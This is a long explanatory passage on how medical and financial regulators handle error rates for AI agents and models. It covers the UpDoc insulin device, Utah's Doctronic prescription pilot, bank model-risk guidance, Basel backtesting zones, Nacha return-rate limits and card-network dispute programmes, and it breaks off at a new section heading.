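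The rules also limit the effect of a mistake. By default, the dose cannot change by more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 40 units could go no higher than 48 at the next adjustment. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc did not undergo a clinical trial, so it had no minimum trial accuracy to reach. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the company submitted usability studies with patients and clinicians, software documentation and a risk analysis, and that the FDA found them acceptable. The summary reports no error rate for UpDoc's conversations.

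The numbers in the decision summary apply to future changes. Modified software has to pass 100% of its automated tests, data from a new source has to match manually entered values exactly, and the rate of wrong unit conversions has to be zero. The company's own summary lists five kinds of change that the plan allows:

- adjusting default settings and definitions, such as the target range for blood sugar
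- adding new insulin products
- extending the dosing options, for example to cover meals
- improving the interface or translating it, for example into Spanish
- accepting the same data from new sources, such as another glucose monitor

The changes must leave the core dosing logic intact. The listed changes do not include replacing the model behind the conversation. The company must assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission.

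A zero-error requirement is realistic for fixed rules, because the same inputs always produce the same dose, but it does not cover every error that can occur in a conversation. If the agent heard a reading of 115 as 150, the calculator could apply the clinician's rules perfectly and still recommend too much insulin. The 20% cap would reduce the harm, but estimating the risk would require knowing how often the agent records a wrong number.

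Sources disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a regulated generative AI device. Innolitics says the device shows that the FDA can clear a narrow function based on a large language model, provided a clinician supervises it. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's decision summary does not resolve this because it never mentions a language model.

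Much of the disagreement is about what "regulated" means. Innolitics says a language model is already inside a regulated product, because UpDoc's conversational agent is part of a device that the FDA cleared. But the model collects information, and fixed rules choose the dose. The clearance is therefore weak evidence about how the FDA would treat a model that made the medical decision itself, and it provides no pass mark for one.

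### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing an AI system that is meant to make such decisions eventually. In January 2026 the state agreed with Doctronic, a health technology company, to waive some state rules so that the company's AI can renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI checks for side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and asks whether the medicine is still working. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

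The pilot has three phases, described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026):

| Phase | Review by a clinician |
|---|---|
| One | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | A clinician reviews the prescription soon after the AI issues it |
| Three | Clinicians check a random sample of the AI's outputs |

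Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase One before it can start Phase Two, and the state must consider the AI safe in both phases before Phase Three can start. The state's letter does not specify what rate of agreement with physicians would count as consistent safety. Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether the first stage covers 250 cases in total or 250 for each of the ten classes of drug, which would make 2,500. The letter gives neither the 250 total nor the 250 per class.

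The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, with separate rates for the prescription renewals it accepts and those it denies. Separate rates are useful because wrongly accepting a renewal can leave a patient on a dangerous drug, while wrongly denying one can leave them without a drug they need. Doctronic must also report complaints, harm to patients and its results against the benchmarks for each phase. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

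At launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). In the pilot's early results, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. The two agreement rates cover different tasks, so the lower one does not mean the system got worse, but it illustrates why a launch claim is a poor substitute for results from actual use.

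A disagreement is not necessarily the AI's mistake, and it may not be serious. Each disagreement gets a second review that rates the risk to the patient. After about three months, the reported cases were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

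Agreement may also be higher than it would be in a blind test, because the physicians approve renewals that the AI has already prepared. Accepting a plausible recommendation is easier than reaching the same one independently. In a shadow deployment, physicians would decide without seeing the AI's answer.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians has also objected to the pilot.

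The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was already reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Board's role was advisory. It invited the Board to look at the agreement and escalation rates as they came in. The reply addresses the risk in Phase One well, but the Board's main concern applies more to the later phases, when patients could receive drugs before a physician reviewed the request.

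In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed the related complaint that the AI may lack a patient's full medical record. It pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record, so requiring one would hold the AI to a higher standard than existing services. The Office also conceded that missing information matters most for chronic conditions. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, without making either compulsory.

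It proposed stricter rules for some of the roughly 190 drugs on the pilot's list. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and refer any worrying answer to a physician. Patients would also need a physician visit at around day 90 and up-to-date laboratory results. Unlike a single agreement rate for all 190 drugs, these rules take into account how much harm each drug can do.

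The pilot was still in Phase One when the Office issued the memorandum on 6 May 2026. The Board dates the 12-month agreement to 6 January 2026, so it is due to end in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

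## How banks manage model error without a fixed limit

Bank supervisors do not set a maximum error rate for most bank models, although numerical tests exist for trading models. Supervisors expect each bank to measure its models' errors, decide how much error it can accept and act when a model's error exceeds that amount. Banks call this process model risk management. Model risk is the possibility of loss from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs.

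The process developed around models that estimate quantities, such as a borrower's chance of default. US supervisors left AI agents out of their current guidance on it, so a bank that wants to use one has to work out how much of the process still applies.

### One credit model from approval to breach

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank lends if the estimate is below 8%. It makes 40,000 loans a year and loses about $6,000 on each default. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

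The bank first enters the model in an inventory, which records its owner, data and purpose. The purpose matters because a sound model can still do damage when used for another purpose. If the small-business team uses the model, its estimates might be badly off even though the code is the same.

The bank then rates the model's materiality, or how much depends on it. The model predicts 1,200 defaults a year, which would cost $7.2 million. If defaults were a third higher than predicted, the bank would lose another $2.4 million, so it gives the model a high rating and a full review before use. A model that forecasts how much cash a branch's ATMs need would get a lighter review.

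Reviewers, usually called validators, start with the reasoning behind the model. They ask why each input should predict default and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the people who will apply. They might find that all the data come from years of low unemployment and include no recession. They would also notice that the bank has no repayment records for people it rejected, so it can't tell from default figures whether the model is turning away good borrowers.

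The validators should not be the people who built the model. The 2011 US guidance called their job "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on launching the model, and they have no influence if nobody has to answer their objections.

Once the loans are a year old, the bank can compare predictions with outcomes:

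| Average predicted chance of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 | 1.04 |
| 2.5% | 20,000 | 500 | 520 | 1.04 |
| 6% | 10,000 | 600 | 876 | 1.46 |
| All loans | 40,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1.25 |

Model error in this table appears only across many loans, when a group predicted to default 6% of the time defaults almost 9% of the time. If the model gives one borrower a 6% chance of default and that borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right.

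The bank judges whether 1.25 is too high against a threshold it sets before the results come in. Suppose its board will accept up to $1.5 million a year in unexpected losses from this model. That is 250 extra defaults, or about 21% more than predicted. The bank therefore sets a limit of 1.20, above which the model may not approve loans alone, and a trigger of 1.10, above which the validators must investigate.

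The result breaches the limit, and chance is a poor explanation. If borrowers defaulted independently, a predicted total of 1,200 defaults would normally vary by only about 34 in either direction. A smaller lender with 12 predicted defaults and 15 actual ones would have the same ratio but almost no evidence of a problem.

The model's owner reports the breach to the bank's risk committee, and staff take over decisions on the riskiest group of applicants. As a temporary fix, the bank raises the model's estimates for that group by 46%. This brings the group's average estimated chance of default to 8.8%, above the 8% cut-off, so the bank stops lending to many of these applicants. The validators trace the problem to a new comparison website, whose users often apply to several lenders in the same week. The developers add data on recent applications, the validators test the new version, and the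 committee lets it approve loans again.

By then the bank has lost $1.8 million more than it expected. A bank that relied only on full-year outcomes would always find out late, so it would probably also watch for early signs, such as borrowers who miss one of their first three payments.

An agent is easier to judge than the credit model in one respect, because the bank can count failures directly by checking whether each payment went to the right account. But the credit model does the same narrow calculation every time, whereas an agent can fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the table.

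### The 2011 guidance and its 2026 replacement

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued the first joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people thought it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places.

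On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The OCC (2026) described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The steps in the loan example remain, but banks have more freedom to fit them to their size and to the importance of each model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

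The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition includes the loan model but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If an agent collects an applicant's details and passes them to the loan model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. The agent could record an income of $38,000 as $83,000, and a thoroughly validated model would then approve a loan it should have refused.

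Banks still have to manage the risk from agents. A footnote in the guidance, quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, leaves the controls for tools outside the guidance to a bank's own risk management and governance. Cutover, which sells software to banks, concludes that they must extend a method built for quantitative models to cover agents.

The guidance is also unenforceable, even for the models it covers, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Davis Polk points out that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC and the FDIC have issued a joint rule on such practices. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC wants its supervisors to focus on the most significant risks. At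 a large bank, an agent that wrongly charges a few thousand customers $30 each might not count as one of those risks.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on model risk "in the near future" that would pay particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request from late April to early June. In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, not a request for information.

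### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) on 4 November 2026. Its title uses the new federal term for AI. The bulletin applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

The framework creates no requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes a milder version of this point, treating the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider.

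The framework groups sixteen components into six "pillars". The table illustrates them with an imaginary agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | It may pay invoices up to $10,000 but may not add a supplier |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Money goes to a stranger and the bank cannot get it back |
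| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system rejects accounts that are not on a list |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named executive receives the failure figures every week |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps working | Staff can suspend the agent and pay urgent invoices themselves |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Auditors submit fake invoices every quarter |

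The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the agent that pays suppliers sends money to the wrong account, the bank has an operational loss, and if a lending agent breaks a disclosure rule, it has a compliance problem. This approach avoids creating a second bureaucracy for risks that banks already manage, but it could also hide a shared cause. If the same AI model runs the payment, fraud and customer service agents, one fault could affect all three, but the framework does not require the bank to add up its AI risk across categories.

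### Classification by consequence and transfer of agency

Under the framework, a bank may classify an AI system by the potential consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how far the bank lets the system decide and act. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

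The example also shows a gap in the April guidance. The guidance generally doesn't treat software that follows fixed rules as a "model", so a bank could have validated its loan model extensively but done much less to check a simple program that moves money.

Morrison Foerster lists more factors a bank could consider, including whether the action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, how broad the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on it. The framework also contains an illustrative, optional method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

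A bank that designed its own tiers could score each use from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on a few of these factors. The scores below are invented and are not the OCC's:

| Use | Consequence | Difficulty of reversal | Freedom to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model that drafts internal memos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent that refunds card fees up to $50 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent that proposes $50,000 payments for staff to approve | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
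| Rules-based agent that sends $50,000 payments itself | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The bank might count totals of 3 or 4 as low risk, 5 or 6 as medium and 7 or more as high. One weakness of adding up scores is that a system with a 3 for consequence and a 1 for everything else would total 5, the same as the agent that refunds small fees. The bank could fix this by putting every system with a 3 for consequence in the high tier.

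A higher tier may justify tighter limits on what the agent can do alone, more independent validation and better recovery plans. As with the classes for medical software, the tier affects how much work the bank does but does not set a maximum failure rate. The bank could set a maximum for each tier, such as one failure in 200 for low-risk uses and one in 20,000 for high-risk uses, but it would have to justify both figures itself.

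### Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop

Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the system carries it out. Human-on-the-loop means a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC's framework is an example of human-in-the-loop work, since AI helped prepare it and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

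For the supplier agent, an employee in the loop would approve each payment. An employee on the loop would watch the agent make payments and stop it if something looked wrong. If payments leave within two seconds and the bank cannot recall them, the employee on the loop has the practical ability to prevent the next bad payment but not the current one.

Phase One of Utah's prescription pilot puts a physician in the loop. In Phase Two, a clinician reviews each prescription after the AI has issued it, which counts as human-on-the-loop only if the clinician can reach the pharmacy before the patient takes the drug.

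A bank may choose between the two arrangements based on how serious a failure would be, how easily it could be reversed and how many cases the agent handles. Volume is often the deciding factor. An agent that makes a million payments a year makes about 4,000 each working day. At two minutes per review, approving them all would take 133 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 17 people. Most banks would rather put a person in the loop for large or unusual payments and on the loop for the rest. These figures don't show how many errors the reviewers would catch.

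In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI with electronic trading, which first gave people information, then worked alongside them and finally executed trades itself. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he wanted clear controls between those stages. A bank could make such a control numerical by having a person review the agent's proposals until it has made, say, 10,000 with no more than five failures.

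Most banks still seem to be at the earlier stages. In May 2026 the OCC supported their "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, which builds human oversight into the work, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Banks were using these tools mainly for productivity and customer experience.

### Average performance and rare harmful events

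Under the OCC's framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. An agent that moves money needs both, but the loan model mostly needs monitoring of average performance, because its losses come from many defaults of similar size.

Suppose an agent makes a million payments a year and 0.5% of them fail. Almost all of these 5,000 failures are short delays, but five are large payments to a fraudster who has sent the bank false account details. If staff review 1,000 random payments a month, they will see about 60 failures in a year, which is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they will have only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the five frauds.

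The bank should check every payment for a known warning sign, such as a recent change to the supplier's account details, and hold the suspicious ones for a person to review. Simply reviewing twice as many payments would barely help. The bank could then add reviewers when the weekly failure rate exceeds 0.6%, and suspend the agent after a single large payment to a fraudster.

Suspending an agent only works if the bank can manage without it. A bank that has dismissed everyone who knew how to pay suppliers, for example, would find it hard to suspend the agent that pays them, even when its own trigger for suspension is met. For more autonomous or consequential uses, the framework suggests that banks may document and test how they would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep operating.

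Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (October 2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. They reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

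### How other supervisors cover agents

US states supervise about 79% of the country's banks, and in September 2026 their examiners got their own guide to inspecting AI. It contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

Some foreign supervisors define models more broadly than the US agencies do. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued model risk principles in 2023 that count a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, whereas the US definition requires a quantitative estimate. An AI system that writes an assessment of a borrower could therefore be covered in Britain. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital.

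Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further in November 2025, proposing guidelines that explicitly include generative AI and AI agents.

| Supervisor | Are AI agents covered? | What determines the level of scrutiny |
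|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, April 2026 | No | Materiality and the bank's risk profile |
| OCC examiners, November 2026 | Yes | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight |
| PRA | Probably, if the agent meets the definition of a model | Materiality and complexity |
| OSFI | Probably, from May 2027 | The model's risk rating |
| MAS, as proposed | Yes | Impact, complexity and the bank's reliance on the AI |

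None of the three foreign supervisors sets a maximum error rate for agents. They differ mainly in whether a bank can treat its agent as part of an existing system of inventories, ratings and validation, or has to build the equivalent itself.

### Who should choose the number

Some people in banking think US supervisors have left too much open. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, had already complained that supervisors interpreted the old guidance inconsistently, although it agreed that the principles should apply to AI. Bankers have now objected both to detailed guidance and to its absence, which is understandable because they want flexibility in designing systems but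 also want to know how examiners will judge them.

Others see less of a problem. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that AI is moving faster than existing validation methods but says banks should still build their controls around the risk.

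The supervisors avoid detailed requirements mainly because banks differ. The OCC notes in its April bulletin that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another that has different risks or uses the model for a different purpose. A single limit for all agents would be too strict for some and too loose for others, and separate limits for every use would soon be out of date.

There is also a legal reason for the lack of a fixed limit. Under the OCC's rule on supervisory guidance, any numerical threshold in guidance is only an example, and examiners cannot criticise a bank for missing it. A limit of 0.5% in the OCC's November framework would therefore not have been binding. A binding limit would need a statute or a formal regulation, which takes much longer to change than an examiner's guide.

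These are good reasons not to set a single limit, but they don't show that a bank will choose a sensible limit itself. Broad categories can hide differences in risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators treated very different securities as equally safe because they all had a AAA rating. Two agents in a bank's "medium" tier could differ just as much, especially if the bank has never measured how often either fails.

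A bank's own tolerance for error is most trustworthy when the bank pays for the errors. If the loan model underestimates defaults, the bank loses $6,000 each time, so it has good reason to notice. If an agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim for a $200 refund, the bank keeps the $200 unless the customer complains. A board that considered only the bank's losses when setting its limit might therefore tolerate far more failures than customers would.

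Examiners could address much of this without setting a limit themselves. They could ask the bank to write down its own limit before launch, explain how that limit accounts for customers' losses as well as the bank's, and show what happened the last time a result exceeded it. The OCC's framework already covers thresholds, reporting and escalation, so examiners could ask these questions now, but the bank isn't required to have a limit.

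## Numerical limits in trading and payments

Regulators and payment networks set fixed limits on errors that are easy to count. A bank must hold more capital if its trading model underestimates losses on more than a few days a year, and a company that takes money from customers' accounts must keep returned payments to a small share of the total. These rules were not written for AI agents, but a disputed payment counts toward the limit whether a person or an agent took it.

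### The Basel test for trading models

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies must fund itself partly with capital, which can absorb losses. Some banks use their own models to work out how much capital their trading requires. To test such a model, the bank uses it to estimate value-at-risk each day, which is the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A day when the loss exceeds value-at-risk is called an exception, such as a day when the bank loses $12 million and value-at-risk is $10 million.

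The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors whose standards countries write into their own rules, introduced the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Under the committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, a bank counts exceptions over the past 250 trading days, or about a year. It makes one count using its actual results and another using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception.

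The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber (formerly yellow) or red zone and sets a multiplier for the bank's own estimate of its trading risk. The last column shows the capital required for an estimate of $100 million, ignoring other parts of the calculation.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $150 million |
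| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | $170 million |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | $176 million |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | $183 million |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | $188 million |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | $192 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | $200 million |

In the amber zone, the bank can explain its exceptions before the supervisor acts. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may stop the bank from using the model.

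### Why the zones start at five and ten

A correct model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but the count will vary by chance. If each day is independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly k exceptions:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more. Its chance of producing ten or more is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

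The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* derives the boundaries from these probabilities. Amber starts at five exceptions, the lowest count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer (95.88%). Red starts at ten, where the same probability reaches 99.99%.

The test is much less reliable at catching bad models. The table, calculated from the Committee's figures, shows the test's results for models with different true exception rates.

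| True exception rate | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended exception rate (2%) stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and one with three times the rate stays there about one time in eight. Starting the amber zone at three exceptions would let only 12% of the 2% models through, but it would also flag 46% of correct models. The Committee rejected a single threshold because none would keep both kinds of mistake rare. As a compromise, a bank whose result falls in the amber zone pays somewhat more but usually keeps its model.

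The extra capital is also partly a correction to the model's estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true exception rate of 2%. If trading results were normally distributed, raising the estimate by about 13% would bring the rate back to 1%, and the increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is 13%. The Committee says it also took account of "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

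Individual trading desks face a stricter penalty. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate capital for all of that desk's positions with the regulators' standard formula. A second test, based on a loss that the desk should exceed on 2.5% of days, allows up to 30 exceptions.

The count does not reflect the size of a loss. If value-at-risk is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception. The assumption that days are independent is also doubtful, because a market crash can cause several exceptions in a week. A model that is correct on average could therefore reach the red zone more often than one time in 4,000.

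### Nacha's limits on returned payments

Many Americans pay bills by letting a company take money directly from their bank accounts. These debits travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, whose rules Nacha writes and enforces. When the customer's bank sends a debit back, it is called a return. Nacha's *How to Calculate Unauthorized Return Rate Threshold* (2025) gives three levels, which apply to each company that collects money:

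| Return rate | Returns that count | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The customer did not authorise the debit, or withdrew permission | 0.5% |
| Administrative | The account is closed or does not exist, or its number is invalid | 3% |
| Overall | All returns, including those for lack of funds | 15% |

The rate is the number of debits returned in the past 60 days or two calendar months, usually divided by the number sent in the same period. In Nacha's example, a company sends 60,000 debits in April and 40,000 in May. Customers' banks return 300 and then 200 as unauthorised, so the company's rate is exactly 0.5%.

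*Nacha Fines Explained* (Cone, 2026) confirms the 0.5% and 15% figures but gives 1% for administrative returns. The 1% figure is probably a mistake, since Nacha's own guide gives 3%.

Only the 0.5% level is a firm limit. Nacha's *Improving ACH Network Quality* (2019) and Cone together describe what happens when a company exceeds it:

1. Nacha notices the high rate in the network's data and writes to the company's bank.
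2. The bank has ten banking days to report the actual rate, explain it and submit a plan.
3. The company has 30 days to bring the rate below 0.5%.
4. Nacha monitors the rate for another 180 days.
5. If the rate does not fall or does not stay down, a panel of industry peers can fine the bank up to $100,000 a month.
6. If the problem lasts three more months, the maximum rises to $500,000 a month, and the company may lose the right to send debits.

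Exceeding 3% or 15% only opens an inquiry, after which the panel may order the bank to reduce the rate.

Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. PaymentsFirst (2026), a payments association, describes real cases with the names changed. One company's rate rose from 0.64% to 0.69% during the 30 days it had to fix the problem, and its bank paid a single fine of $5,000. Another company's rate started at 6.23%, and its bank paid $5,000 and later $10,000 a month until the bank dropped the company after 23 months. According to Nacha's *2025 ACH Rules Compliance Snapshot* (2026), the panel imposed 242 fines that year for all kinds of violations, totaling $750,750, or about $3,100 each. Companies therefore probably worry more about losing access to the network than about the fines.

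The cases also show that a return rate can be a poor measure of how often a company makes mistakes. A healthcare payment processor had 458 unauthorised returns out of 34,948 debits, or 1.31%. It had permission for the debits, but many of its business customers had not updated the filters on their accounts, so their banks rejected the payments automatically. Another company's rate rose after many of its registered users moved to a competing payment service, because most of its remaining payments came from one-off guests, who tend to have more returns. In a third case, the bank pointed out that its client's rate would fall as the number of payments grew, but this would not help anyone whose money the client had taken without permission.

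Nacha chose the 0.5% limit to identify outliers and did not base it on how much harm customers should bear. The limit had been 1% since 2008. By 2012 the average unauthorised rate was 0.03%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Is It the Right Time for Lower ACH Return Rate Thresholds?* (2013), so the new limit was about 17 times the average. An agent that took unauthorised payments ten times as often as the average company did then would still be within the limit.

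Nacha leaves the choice of controls to the bank. Jeffcoat (2026), in *Is There an Industry Standard for Reviewing Unauthorized Return Rates?*, calls the bank's duty "outcome-based, not method-based". By contrast, US guidance on model risk describes the method in detail and leaves the acceptable error rate to the bank.

### Visa's limits on disputes and fraud

Card networks count disputes, in which a cardholder asks their bank to reverse a payment. In 2025 Visa merged several older schemes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which covers online and other payments made without presenting a card. An acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for merchants. Visa (2025) calculates one ratio each month for both:

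ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

The table shows the levels now in force in most regions. They generally apply only in months with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. The fees come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, and the early-warning level comes from *Visa*, a guide from Solidgate, another payment company.

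| Who | Level | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | Early warning | 0.4% to below 0.5% | None |
| Acquirer | Above standard | 0.5% to below 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer | Excessive | 0.7% or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Merchant | Excessive | 1.5% or more | $8 |

The merchant limit fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. It is still 2.2% in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the minimum count is lower. Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* also lists a "non-compliant" merchant level of 0.5% and five reports or disputes a month, at which Visa may charge fees.

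A merchant or acquirer that has stayed out of the programme for 12 months gets three months to fix the problem before any fees apply, according to Solidgate. It must submit a plan every month explaining the cause and the remedy, and it leaves the programme after one month below the limit.

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage subscriptions and takes 100,000 online Visa payments in a month. Visa receives 900 disputes and 700 fraud reports, so the ratio is 1.6% and the fee, once any grace period is over, is $12,800. But the same payment can appear in both counts. If cardholders disputed all 700 of the payments reported as fraud, the two counts cover only 900 separate payments, or 0.9% of the total. Visa also counts disputes that the merchant later wins. Stripe explains that waiting for outcomes could take months and that the networks care more about preventing disputes than about who wins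 them.

Mastercard divides this month's disputes by last month's payments, so its rate can be very different from Visa's. Suppose a shop takes 200,000 payments on each network in December and 100,000 in January, and cardholders on each network dispute 2,000 payments in January. With no separate fraud reports, the shop's January rate is 2% at Visa, which is excessive, but 1% at Mastercard, which is below the 1.5% limit. Mastercard's fines also rise the longer a merchant stays over the limit. A merchant that stays between 1.5% and 3% pays nothing in the first month, $1,000 in the second and $100,000 a month from the nineteenth.

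Minimum counts protect small merchants from penalties based on a handful of disputes, but they let a new business do considerable damage before monitoring begins. In October 2026 Visa started a separate programme in the Asia-Pacific region to find risky businesses earlier. Visa looks at several signals together, including fraud, disputes and declined payments, and does not publish its thresholds. A new shop that uses an agent to take payments could therefore face a penalty without having crossed any published limit.

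### Impact tolerances in Britain

British regulators limit how long a financial service may be disrupted, but not how often. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks, insurers and many other financial firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm to customers or threatens the firm or the financial system. Firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

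Each firm chooses its own tolerance, which must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for outgoing payments. One 30-hour outage would exceed it, but thirty one-hour outages would not, even though the total disruption is the same. The rules are based on the assumption that failures will happen, as is IEC 62304's method for classifying medical software.

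When a bank uses an agent to send payments, the tolerance mainly tests the bank's fallback. If the agent stops working at 9 a.m., staff need to be able to send urgent payments themselves before 9 a.m. the next day. A tolerance measured only in hours is less useful if the agent keeps running but sends money to the wrong people, because the service may appear normal.

### Which agent failures can be counted

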